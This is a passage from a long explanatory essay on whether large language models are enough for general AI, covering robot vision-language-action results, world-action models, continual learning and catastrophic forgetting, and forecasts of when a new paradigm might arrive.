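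Physical Intelligence also trained versions of the model without parts of the data. When a person asked for an unfamiliar kind of object, the full model chose the right one 94 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 80 per cent without the web data, and to 33 per cent without recordings of stationary robots in many other homes. Leaving out the web data made no difference to this score for familiar kinds of object. So web data helped the robot recognise new things, but the recordings helped more. But every version started from a pretrained vision-language network, so the experiment doesn't show how well a robot could do without one.

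### Learning from the robots' own attempts

A robot that only imitates people can't learn from its own mistakes. *π*0.6* (2025) adds a form of RL called RECAP, which *ExToken* (2026) summarises. A second network learns from recorded attempts to estimate how well an attempt is going. Software then labels each action as better or worse than expected. If the estimate drops after the robot pulls a sleeve, for example, that pull is labelled "worse". The VLA trains on all the attempts with their labels. When the robot is working, the VLA always receives the "better" label, so it can learn from failures without repeating them.

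Physical Intelligence reported that this more than doubled the number of successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. But the company trained a separate specialist model for each job, such as folding laundry or making espresso. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained one general model partly on recordings of those specialists at work. The general model matched the specialists on all the tasks compared, and was faster at folding varied laundry and building boxes.

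People had also labelled the recordings with the quality of the work and any mistakes. With these labels, the model kept improving as it trained on more low-quality laundry recordings, which could otherwise make it worse.

### The strongest results of 2026

| System | Test | Reported success |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 (April) | Tasks in its training data | Often over 90% |
| π0.7 | New tasks, or tasks new to that robot | 60–80% |
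| Gemini Robotics 2 (July) | Humanoid picks up an object from a shelf, a table or the floor | 76%, 68%, 46% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Five-fingered hand unscrews or screws in a bulb | 92%, 36% |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | Five-fingered hand ties a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Helix 2.5 (September) | Complete chores in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |

The Gemini figures come from Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The figures for Helix, a model from the robot maker Figure, come from Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The table can't be used to rank the systems because the tests differ too much.

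In one of its best results, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which it had no folding data, and succeeded 80 per cent of the time. Ten experienced operators, who controlled the same arms remotely and had never folded shirts with them, succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. This is impressive evidence of adaptation, although the operators would surely have done better with their own hands.

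LeCun's challenge concerns tasks that a robot has never practised. π0.7 could do some short ones on request, such as wiping headphones, though nobody had deliberately collected data for them. It usually failed to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives success rates of 5 per cent without guidance and 95 per cent with instructions from a person. Ai and colleagues then used people's step-by-step instructions to train a model to give the instructions, and the robot did about as well with the model as with a person. Apparently the robot could already make most of the movements but couldn't work out their order.

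The air fryer was not entirely new to the model. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the training data showed a different robot arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. Physical Intelligence considers those recordings quite different from the test, but admits that it can't be certain which tasks are new in such a large collection.

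Google DeepMind uses a separate language model for planning. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how this model breaks a request into steps, passes them to the vision-language-action model (VLA) and checks whether each one worked. The company says a smaller version of the VLA can learn to control a new kind of two-armed robot from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

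The previous version shows that such models have most trouble with new movements. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* gives average progress as 0.83 out of 1 on familiar tasks, 0.81 when the scene looked different, 0.76 when the instructions were new, and 0.54 when the robot had to make new movements. This is what one would expect if pretraining on text and images taught the model to recognise objects and follow instructions, but not how to move.

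Companies ran all of these tests on their own robots, and no common benchmark is widely accepted. The closest thing to an independent evaluation is Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, February 2026), which reviewed published evidence but included no new trials. Rivière and Denain judged that folding laundry and tidying were the household tasks closest to real use, and that few demonstrations of other tasks had shown a robot coping with new objects or places. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Warehouse robots could pick up varied items with over 99 per cent reliability, but a company can design a warehouse around its robots.

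Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) offers customers a service for training the company's models further on their own data, so the company doesn't yet expect one model to do every job on request. Dina (2026) reports in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* that the company had no revenue in late October, when it was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion. LeCun's claim that no robot can do a task it wasn't trained to do is now too strong for short, simple tasks, but still close to true for longer ones.

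### Robots that start from video

The main rival to the VLA is the world-action model, which starts from a network that generates video. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, explains that world-action models learn to predict future camera images as well as the robot's actions. Like the system LeCun proposes, they learn how scenes change, but they usually predict images or compressed versions of them, which he considers wasteful.

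*OpenWAM* (2026) compares world-action models with VLAs on the same simulated tasks. In its cleanest comparison, where neither model had trained on other robot data beforehand, the world-action model did better on tasks like those in its training data, while VLAs adapted better to unfamiliar conditions. The paper concludes that enough varied training data could make up for either weakness. This is some evidence against LeCun, who would expect the model that predicts the world to cope better with novelty.

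*Beyond Task Success* (2026) looks at how the robots behaved as well as whether they succeeded. World-action models often moved the right object further towards its goal and disturbed other objects less. This study also used only simulations and publicly available models, and it can't show that predicting the future caused the difference.

A developer can also combine a vision-language-action model (VLA) with a world model. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a VLA proposed eight possible actions and a world model chose among them. The success rate on 16 simulated tasks rose from 65 to 77 per cent. With variants of familiar objects, it rose from 25 to 49 per cent. With new objects or movements, it stayed near zero, because the VLA proposed no good actions for the world model to choose from.

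π0.7 is itself a combination. A separate image-generating world model draws what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and the VLA tries to reach that state. The drawings were essential when researchers asked the robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, the reverse of what its training data showed.

No one has published a fair comparison on real robots, in which both kinds of model get the same training data, computing power, robot and tasks. V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed a cup 80 per cent of the time, and π0.7 had the same success rate with T-shirts. But a cup is much easier to handle than a T-shirt, and V-JEPA 2 had far less robot data.

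### Whether general AI needs physical skill

General AI as defined here covers only cognitive tasks, so it doesn't require a robot, though Metaculus's harder question does. The San Diego researchers cite Stephen Hawking as evidence that a body isn't essential, but he understood how objects behave and could have explained how to make a cup of tea. General AI probably doesn't need motor skill, but it would still need that understanding for cognitive work such as designing a machine or planning a repair.

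On this view, the low success rates of robots are weak evidence of how close general AI is. A robot may drop a cup because its gripper is clumsy, even if the model's plan was correct. Robotics, one of the hardest tests of whether LLMs are sufficient for general AI, then no longer counts, and LeCun's objection matters only where LLMs make mistakes in cognitive work because they misunderstand the physical world. This view doesn't support the claim that LLMs are necessary for general AI.

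The argument for requiring physical skill is that much human work is physical, and a machine that can't do any of it seems less than general. If physical skill is required, general AI is farther away, because it would have to match most adults, who could fold towels or make a bed in almost any home. The purest form of the sufficiency claim also fails, since every robot described here needed data on movement that text doesn't contain. The broader form could still be true, because a pretrained language network is the largest part of π0.7. World-action models would be evidence against the necessity claim if they came to control robots as well as VLAs do, but they would also have to match LLMs at everything else.

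### Architecture, data or hardware

Most of the robots' training examples come from people controlling them remotely. If a person can do a task this way, the robot's hardware isn't what stops a model from doing it. Hardware does matter for finer work, such as unlocking a door with a key. Physical Intelligence's robot did this without any sense of force, which the designer of that challenge considered extremely hard.

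The evidence that data are a major obstacle is stronger. Figure's model completed 56 per cent of its trials in unfamiliar homes, but only 9 per cent when the company trained it without its large collection of recorded human behaviour and kept other training conditions the same. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that people upload 30 minutes of such video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. That is over 100 times the 400 hours of data π0.5 was trained on from its own kind of robot. LLM developers could find trillions of words on the internet, but robot companies have to pay for most of their data.

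Figure's experiment doesn't show that more data would remove the remaining 44 per cent of failures. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) attributes VLAs' weaknesses partly to their training data and partly to unstable links between what they see, what they decide and how they move. That instability could come from the architecture. But *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) found no single best way to add prediction of the future to a VLA, because the best design depended on task length, how much the scene changed and how many demonstrations were available.

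More data could make robots reliable without answering LeCun's challenge, which is about how little practice a person needs. Physical Intelligence has come close to testing whether robots can learn from as little. According to Rivière and Denain, it collected less than nine hours of data per task for most of a set of difficult challenges called the Robot Olympics, and its robots succeeded about 52 per cent of the time. Nine hours is roughly the amount of practice LeCun had in mind, but the success rate is far below what a teenager needs to get a driving licence.

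## Learning after deployment

Physical Intelligence's robots learned their tasks before they started work, while the company was still changing their weights. A deployed LLM's weights are also frozen, so it lacks continual learning, the ability to keep improving in use. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a user who explains something to a model and later starts a new conversation, where the model no longer has the explanation.

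### A year of work in tokens

New information can reach a deployed model only through its context, which has a maximum length. When the context is full, the software running the model has to cut or summarise the oldest part.

A year at work contains far more language than a context of a million tokens can hold. Speech at 150 words a minute for 2,000 working hours comes to 18 million words, or about 24 million tokens at three-quarters of a word per token. A million tokens would cover about 83 hours of it, or two working weeks. This estimate leaves out everything an employee sees or reads, but nobody remembers a year of conversation word for word either, and a good employee retains only a small part of it in a usable form.

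Extending the context takes a lot of computation and memory. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so 24 times as much text requires about 576 times as many comparisons. The model also stores intermediate results for every token. If these took a quarter of a megabyte per token, 24 million tokens would fill 6 terabytes for a single user. Engineers can reduce both, though some methods also discard detail.

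### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious alternative is to keep training the model on what it encounters after deployment. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material erases what the model learned before. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989.

Suppose a tiny network has two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. It answers question A with a + b, and the correct answer is 2. It answers question B with a, and the correct answer is 3. Training only on B raises a to 3, which fixes the answer to B but changes the answer to A from 2 to 4. Training on both questions together could find a = 3 and b = −1, which give the correct answer to both, but training on B alone never changes b.

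The same thing happens in language models, where each weight contributes to many answers. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89 per cent, or by 71 per cent with LoRA, a popular method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small added set.

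Developers can limit forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, as in the toy network. But as Lin and colleagues point out, the amount of material to rehearse keeps growing. A modern LLM is also trained in several stages, and developers would need to preserve the results of each.

### Patel's case that this is the missing piece

Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies can't use LLMs like employees mainly because LLMs lack continual learning. He had spent over 100 hours building LLM tools to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated their work five out of ten, but it bothered him more that the work never got better. His human editors had improved by noticing small things about his taste and his audience.

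He compares using an LLM to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and writing better instructions for the next. No instructions would be good enough for a beginner to play well on the first attempt. Within a session, an LLM started to pick up his preferences, but it lost them when the session ended. Summaries didn't solve this, because the programming tool Claude Code would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement when the summary had left out the reason for it.

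Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an update for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He also pointed out that companies spend heavily on training models to use particular software, such as Excel. He reasoned that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that general AI is not close if they won't.

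This argument oversimplifies the case for preparing models for specific jobs, which could pay for itself long before models learn on the job. It is more convincing about general AI. A model that companies had prepared for every existing job might be enormously valuable but still unable to learn a job that didn't exist a year ago, which a capable adult can do.

### The reply that context, notes and retraining may be enough

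Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the best-known reply in a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks broad training and learning in context "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. His best example is programming, where a model can read a company's code and learn in one session what takes a new engineer months. Patel answered that the code is an external memory that most jobs don't have. Amodei thinks an AI video editor could make up for the lack of one by studying old edits, reading viewers' comments and questioning the staff.

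They also disagreed about how hard it is to lengthen context windows. Patel said they had barely grown in two years and that models get worse at using very long ones. Amodei blamed the decline on companies training models on shorter contexts than they later offer, and called the rest an engineering problem. He said Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of a solution within a year or two. He roughly guessed that an AI as good as a human editor with six months' experience was one to three years away, or 2027 to 2029, while Patel guessed 2032.

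Others expect frequent retraining to be enough. A co-author of *AI 2027*, replying to Patel's essay, gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028. In that scenario, companies add a new round of training every week and eventually every day, until AI researchers find a better method. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that RL could work much as human learning does, because people also notice what went well and adjust. In his view, current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but these are differences of degree. He thought a little extra training would probably get models to do Patel's podcast tasks well if somebody made such training easy to use, and that programming agents usually fail for other reasons.

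### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a stronger claim in the LessWrong post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. In his example, a network learns to imitate recordings of a program teaching itself the video game Breakout over a million steps. The program improves by changing its weights, but the network's weights are fixed once its training ends. To keep improving as the program does, the network would have to reproduce the entire learning process in its temporary activations. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, and that the network would learn how to play Breakout but not how to keep improving.

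In the discussion below the post, Byrnes applies this to LLMs with a thought experiment. Developers remove all traces of linear algebra from a model's training data, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model couldn't answer difficult questions that go beyond the books, because understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and the model would have to rebuild that understanding from scratch for each token it produces.

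The number of layers in a model limits how many new ideas it can build on one another. If each idea takes five layers and depends on the one before it, a 100-layer network could work through a chain of at most 20 ideas per token. A student faces no such limit because her brain changes as she studies, so the ideas she learned last week are already familiar.

One reply is that a reasoning model can write down its conclusions, and its early layers can then process them when it produces the next token. RL could also train the model to write explanations it can easily use. Byrnes answers that such notes are only a longer textbook. The disagreement depends on whether a short text can make a new concept immediately usable without the steps that led to it.

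Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Astra succeeded in ARC-AGI-3 with fixed weights and written notes, which counts against the broadest version of Byrnes's view, but those games are short and use familiar ideas such as objects and rotation. Claude's part of the Riemann proof would be a better test if it contained new concepts, but nobody yet understands it well enough to know whether it does.

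Byrnes's main claim is also narrower than its title may suggest. He says that if software collects a model's experience and retrains the model on it, the learning comes from that software and not from imitation. His argument therefore gives reason to doubt long contexts and notes as ways to learn, but it leaves open whether methods that change a model's weights could work. He doubts those methods too, at least when a closed group of LLMs has to invent useful concepts and train itself on them, but that prediction is separate from his main claim.

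### Notes and search in the harness

The simplest remedy, already in wide use, is for the harness to save notes and search them when a related task comes up. This extends an LLM without changing its weights, so it can't cause catastrophic forgetting. Users can also read, correct or delete the notes.

The clearest result is Astra's much higher ARC-AGI-3 score with OpenAI's memory features, but that memory only had to last for one game. Over months, searching the saved notes becomes a weak point. If a task depends on five separate notes and the search has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, it finds all five only 59 per cent of the time. Some knowledge is also hard to write down, as Patel's saxophone example illustrates.

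Standard benchmarks measure what a system can do on one occasion, so they provide little information about how well it learns after deployment. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, argues for tests of how much agents learn. An agent might score 80 per cent on both its first task and its hundredth, while a person improves from 50 to 90 per cent. An ordinary benchmark would record the agent's higher score at the start but not the person's higher score by the end.

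### Changing a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues looked for a way to change the weights without the damage they had measured. They replaced part of one of their model's 22 layers with a memory of a million slots, each holding numbers the model can look up. The model uses only a tiny fraction of the slots for each token. But training every slot it uses for a new fact still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar or other general tasks.

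They therefore score each slot by

(its share of lookups for the new text) × log((B + 1) / (b + 1))

where B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and b is the number of those batches that use the slot. They used 1,000 batches. Suppose one slot accounts for 2 per cent of the new lookups but appears in 999 of the ordinary batches. With natural logarithms, its score is about 0.00002. Another slot accounts for only 1 per cent but appears in nine ordinary batches, so it scores 0.046, over 2,000 times as much. Training changes only the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves the rest of the model alone.

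With this method, the model learned the trivia facts as well as it did with ordinary training, but its score on the other questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent under ordinary training. It also forgot less when learning from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia. This is a large improvement, though 1,000 facts is a small fraction of what someone learns in a year. If every further thousand facts lowered the remaining score by another 11 per cent, less than a third of the original score would be left after 10,000. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens, or whether the method can store a skill such as editing video.

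Lin and colleagues had to train their model with the memory from the start. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues added a memory to an existing model with half a billion weights. They replaced parts of three layers, which at first made the model much worse, then trained the new memory on general conversations until the model recovered. It could then learn new facts with less forgetting than under ordinary training. But the best rule for choosing slots differed between the two sets of questions they tried. The paper also gives the size of the recovery data as both 10,000 and 20,000 examples, so its results are best treated as preliminary.

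In February 2026, the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced another method, Doc-to-LoRA, which produces new weights almost immediately. As a commenter on Byrnes's post describes it, the method trains a second network to predict the LoRA weights that a model would get from training on a document, so the model can absorb the document without being trained on it. Byrnes considers this a good idea but not real continual learning. All three methods extend LLMs, and their success would support the view that LLMs need only added parts.

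### Models that write their own training data

A student who rewrites a lecture in her own words usually remembers more of it. SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applies this idea to an LLM. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe how it learns from a passage:

1. The model reads the passage and writes several lists of facts that follow from it.
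2. Software trains a separate copy of the model on each list.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. RL makes the model more likely to write the kind of list that led to the best answers.

The table shows how often a model with 7 billion weights answered correctly after training on one passage or on 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
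| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| With the model's own lists, before RL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| With lists written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| With the model's own lists, after RL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. Training on lists the model wrote after RL worked better than training on lists from the much larger GPT-4.1, but the model still got more than half the questions wrong. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could easily understand when given the text, so a harness that saved the passage would probably have done better for this purpose.

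SEAL doesn't prevent catastrophic forgetting. When the model learned passages one after another, its answers about earlier ones gradually got worse. Testing each list took 30 to 45 seconds, because the software had to train and examine a whole model. The method also needs questions with known answers, which a new employee rarely gets. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a model could in principle change itself with any program, including one that rewrites its harness, but SEAL and this follow-up let the model choose only its training data and a few training settings. SEAL is therefore another extension of an LLM, and the model still depends on a training procedure that people designed.

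### Memory that changes as the model reads

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google (2025) propose a larger change to the network itself. They compare an LLM to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories but can't form new long-term ones. A transformer's attention mechanism takes in every new token immediately, while its feed-forward layers, which store much of its knowledge, never change after training. The researchers' design, Hope, adds memories that update at speeds between these two.

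The fast part builds on Titans, an earlier design in which a small network serves as memory and keeps training as it reads. Each token produces a key, k, and a value, v, and the memory, M, should return the value when it receives the key. In simplified form, the update is

new M = α × old M − η × the gradient of (M(k) − v)²

Here α controls how quickly old contents fade, and η scales each change. Suppose M is a single number that multiplies the key, with M = 4, k = 1, v = 10, α = 1 and η = 0.25. The gradient is 2 × (4 − 10) = −12, so M rises by 3, to 7. If the same pair appears again, M rises by only 1.5, to 8.5. Surprising information therefore changes the memory more than expected information does. In Hope, the parts that produce the keys, the values and the size of each change also adapt during reading, so the model partly learns how to update itself.

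The slow part is a series of feed-forward blocks that change at different intervals. A block that changed every 100 tokens would adapt and forget quickly, while one that changed every 10,000 would keep its contents longer. If a fast block loses something, a slower one may still hold it. Behrouz and colleagues tested Hope on three tasks where a model had to sort text into a growing number of categories. They report that it was more accurate than the other methods they tried, including placing examples in the context.

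These tests are modest compared with six months in a job. The fast memory also starts each new sequence from the same trained state, so its contents would last only if the developer saved them. Behrouz and colleagues deliberately address only the quick first stage of human memory formation. They leave out the slower stage, in which the brain replays and reorganises what it has learned, largely during sleep.

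Hope replaces the standard transformer but can still learn to predict text like any other LLM, and developers can start its slow blocks from an existing transformer's weights. If it succeeded, people who think today's architecture is enough would be wrong, though language models could still be enough. An agent like the one Sutton wants, which never starts from human text, would replace the language model itself.

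### Products that learn from their users

Some companies already update a model's weights based on how people use it. In September 2025 the company behind the code editor Cursor described how it retrains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. It uses reinforcement learning to reward suggestions that users accept, and releases a new version several times a day. The company reported that one new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

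This works because Tab handles hundreds of millions of requests a day, and it is usually clear within seconds whether a suggestion was good. Patel's editors get far less feedback, and it is much vaguer. Every user receives the same version of Tab, so the model gets better at suggesting edits in general but does not adapt to individual programmers. No leading AI company appears to have released a general-purpose LLM with lasting weight updates for each user.

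There are practical reasons for this besides forgetting. Companies test a model before release, and one that changed every day would need daily testing. A malicious user could teach it something harmful, and one customer's secrets could turn up in another's answers. Giving each customer a separate set of LoRA weights would keep their data apart. But it would give up the advantage Patel finds most important, which is that a single model could combine what all its copies had learned and so learn every job at once.

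## What the cases share, where they differ, and what evidence would separate the routes

Current LLMs don't keep learning from their work, but that doesn't settle which kind of system will do so first. The cases so far are hard to compare because they tested different systems on different things.

| Case | Learned from | Added to the LLM | What researchers measured | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
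| Expert forecasts | – | – | Predicted dates | Distance only |
| Benchmark trends | Human text, then RL | Harness | Scores and task length | Distance, sufficiency |
| OpenAI's base models | Human text and code | Nothing | Surprise at unseen code | Sufficiency, purest form |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | Human text, then RL | Notes and memory features | Moves needed to win new games | Sufficiency with a harness |
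| Small ARC networks | The puzzles | No LLM | Puzzles solved | Necessity |
| Riemann proof | Human text, then RL | Lean and a mathematician | One checked proof | Sufficiency with a harness |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video | No LLM | Objects moved | Necessity |
| AlphaZero, Dreamer 4 | Self-play, recorded and imagined play | No LLM | Games won, diamonds found | Necessity |
| π0.7 | Text, images and robot recordings | Movement network, image generator | Chores completed | Sufficiency with additions |
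| Learning after deployment | New text and feedback | Notes or weight updates | Facts and skills kept | Sufficiency with additions |

Only the three systems in the table without an LLM could be evidence against the claim that general AI requires LLMs, and each of them has a narrow range. The LLMs cover far more subjects, but nobody has given another kind of system equally broad training, so the table can't show whether one could have become as broad.

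### Prediction, search and feedback

People who argue about these systems understate how much they have in common. Nearly all of the systems learn by predicting something. A base model predicts the next token, V-JEPA 2 predicts the representation of a hidden part of a video, Dreamer 4 predicts the next frame, and AlphaZero predicts the winner of a game. Most of them also search: AlphaZero explores possible moves, V-JEPA 2 evaluates 800 possible movements at a time, and a reasoning model tries one idea after another in writing. In the most impressive cases, something outside the network, such as the rules of Go, a puzzle's examples or the proof checker Lean, shows which attempts worked.

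This makes it hard to tell how much of an LLM's success comes from language. When an LLM wins a new game or helps prove a theorem, the result is partly evidence for combining prediction, search and feedback, which rival approaches also do.

Human text seems to make reasonable first attempts common enough for RL to improve them, as happened with DeepSeek-R1-Zero in mathematics. It also seems to give one network some knowledge of almost every subject, whereas DeepMind had to train AlphaZero separately for each game. Perhaps video or a rich simulated world could provide the same breadth, but nobody has shown this.

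Checkable feedback may seem more important than it is, because researchers can most easily demonstrate success where they can check the answer. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes a related problem. Once a class of models does well on the tests a field happens to use, it attracts more research and tuning, which improve its results further, and people then conclude that it was better all along. V-JEPA 2 would score zero on a test of written questions, as would a chatbot on a test of gripping cups.

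In four of the cases, people also did much of the planning. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers gave V-JEPA 2 pictures of intermediate goals, gave Dreamer 4 its sub-tasks in order, and coached π0.7 through using an air fryer. Two of these systems are built on language models and two are not, so the problem of deciding what to attempt next remains unsolved on both routes. Astra is a partial exception. It worked out the aims of the ARC-AGI-3 games itself, but those games are short.

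### Whether another route could have worked

Suppose an LLM became the first general AI in 2029. A different system might still have succeeded in 2031 if anyone had kept working on it.

The human brain shows that a very different route exists. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) notes that the brain has about 85 billion neurons, uses about as much power as an electric shaver, and learns through local changes instead of one update calculated for the whole network. Hooker concludes that it is risky to bet on neural networks being the only way, though she doesn't conclude that they will fail.

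Someone who had never encountered any language would probably not match a capable adult at most cognitive tasks. A defender of the necessity claim could cite this, but it shows at most that general AI has to learn a language, not that it has to start as an LLM. People learn language from far fewer words than LLMs do. At 18 million words a year, a person would need about 830,000 years to hear as many words as a large LLM processes in training.

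Chang's own example of a rich store of patterns also suggests a source other than text. A four-year-old can recognise cats after seeing three or four labelled photos, and the child built that store mostly by looking around and watching television.

The best remaining argument that LLMs are necessary for general AI is that their rivals have done so much worse. Hooker explains in her essay why this is weak evidence. She says a research idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

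Neural networks themselves lost this lottery for decades. Researchers invented backpropagation, which works out how each weight contributed to an error, in 1963, and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had used it to train convolutional networks, which later transformed image recognition. But most computers then had processors that passed data to and from memory through a single channel, which made large networks impractically slow. The main AI programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were also much better suited to logical rules than to neural networks.

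Graphics chips, designed for video games and animation, solved the problem because they can do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Anyone who judged neural networks by their results in 1995 would reasonably have called them a dead end.

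Hooker thinks the lottery may be getting harder to win, because companies now design chips specifically for the networks they already sell. Her example is capsule networks, which were meant to recognise objects better from different angles. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives a newer example. Chips built for transformers could lead the field to neglect text diffusion, which produces text by gradually refining a whole passage.

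However, the hardware argument applies to some of the LLM's rivals more than others. V-JEPA 2 and Dreamer 4 run well on the same chips as LLMs, so their main disadvantages are less money and less tuning. The argument is stronger for designs that copy the brain's local learning. People could also use it to excuse ideas that failed because they were bad. Hooker admits it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

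### What a comparison at equal compute would need

The fairest test is to give an LLM and a rival the same amount of computing and try both on the same broad set of tasks. Existing comparisons are too narrow. For example, Dreamer 4 did better than an agent built on a Google language model, but the comparison covered only Minecraft, and the two had very different amounts of pretraining.

An LLM and a rival system need to be compared at several compute budgets, because the one that does worse on a small budget may improve faster as the budget grows. For example, if every tenfold increase in compute cut the LLM's error rate by 10 per cent and the rival's by 20 per cent, the rival would eventually make fewer errors even if it started with more.

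| Compute | LLM's error rate | Rival's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 units | 36.0% | 40.0% |
| 100 units | 32.4% | 32.0% |
| 1,000 units | 29.2% | 25.6% |

The rival overtakes the LLM at about 78 units, so someone who tested both at one unit would have rejected the method that does better at larger budgets. How fast each method's score rises with budget matters as much as the score itself, though nobody can be sure that the trend will continue beyond the largest budget tested.

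The test would also have to count the computing each system uses when it answers, since AlphaZero and reasoning models both get much of their strength from it. Both teams would need the same number of trial runs, because engineers have spent years tuning LLMs. The teams should agree on the tasks before training starts, and the tasks should include physical prediction as well as writing.

Such a test needn't be very expensive. A commenter on the LessWrong post *foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* put the cost of 3 × 10²³ operations, perhaps as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime, at about $200,000. If cost rises in proportion to the number of operations, four training runs, each ten times larger than the last and the largest using 3 × 10²³ operations, would cost about $222,000 per approach before tuning. AMI and Ineffable Intelligence have each raised about $1 billion, so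 either could pay for it. But the result might not hold at the much larger scale of a leading LLM.

### How long a new paradigm might take

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that general AI could be close even if LLMs are not sufficient, because the missing idea could arrive soon. He estimates the wait from the time since the last idea of similar importance. In 2026, the transformer was nine years old and modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, was 16. He concludes that there is a 25 per cent chance of another advance as large as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as large as deep learning within five.

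His figures fit a version of "Lindy's law", the idea that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. If t is the number of years since the last advance, the chance of waiting more than another x years is

P(wait > x) = t / (t + x)

A 25 per cent chance that the wait is over by x means a 75 per cent chance that it is longer:

t / (t + x) = 3/4, so 4t = 3t + 3x, and x = t/3

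That gives 3 years when t is 9, and 5.3 years when t is 16. The median wait equals t, because t / (t + t) is 1/2. The same curve gives a 25 per cent chance of waiting more than 3t, which is 27 years for an advance like the transformer and 48 for one like deep learning. A pessimist could cite those figures with as much justification as Alexander has for citing his.

The nine and 16 years must be medians, because the average wait under this formula is infinite. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about signals from alien technology, derives the version in which the average remaining time is proportional to the age, which requires long waits to be rarer. If nine years were the average wait, the chance of waiting longer than x would be (t / (t + x))², and the chance of the advance within 1.4 years would be 25 per cent.

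The physicist J. Richard Gott made the same formula famous in 1993 by using it to predict how long things such as the Berlin Wall and humanity would last. He reasoned that an observer is unlikely to arrive at a special moment in something's life. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that this reasoning works for a large group of things observed at random times, half of which will be in the first half of their lives, but not for a particular thing whose age is known. The expected future of that thing depends on how long such things usually last. The formula is right only if the chance of each total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T², which means that no length of time is typical.

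Dogs do have a typical lifespan. In 1999 Caves offered Gott $1,000 bets that each of six dogs aged over ten would die before doubling its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. By the formula, Gott had an even chance of winning each bet, but he declined. Caves would have won all six.

AI research also has some characteristic time scales, such as the two to three years Hooker says it takes to develop a new chip. The number of researchers has grown enormously. Nobody knows how to estimate the wait for a new idea from these facts, so Alexander's formula is defensible as a last resort. He treats it as an upper limit because more researchers and AI itself should speed up discovery.

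But one of his arguments conflicts with the formula. He says growth in a field tends to keep the time between advances roughly constant. If advances arrive at random at a constant rate, the time since the last one doesn't affect the chance of another. On his list of landmarks, 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network with several layers, and modern deep learning, and seven more passed before the transformer. These gaps average 25 years, which gives a chance of another advance within three years of 1 − e^(−3/25), or 11 per cent. The chance takes about seven years to reach 25 per cent. Two gaps are far too few to establish an average, but this assumption is as simple as the formula's and more than halves the chance of an early breakthrough.

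The choice of starting date makes an even larger difference:

| Last comparable advance | Years before 2026 | 25 per cent chance within | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
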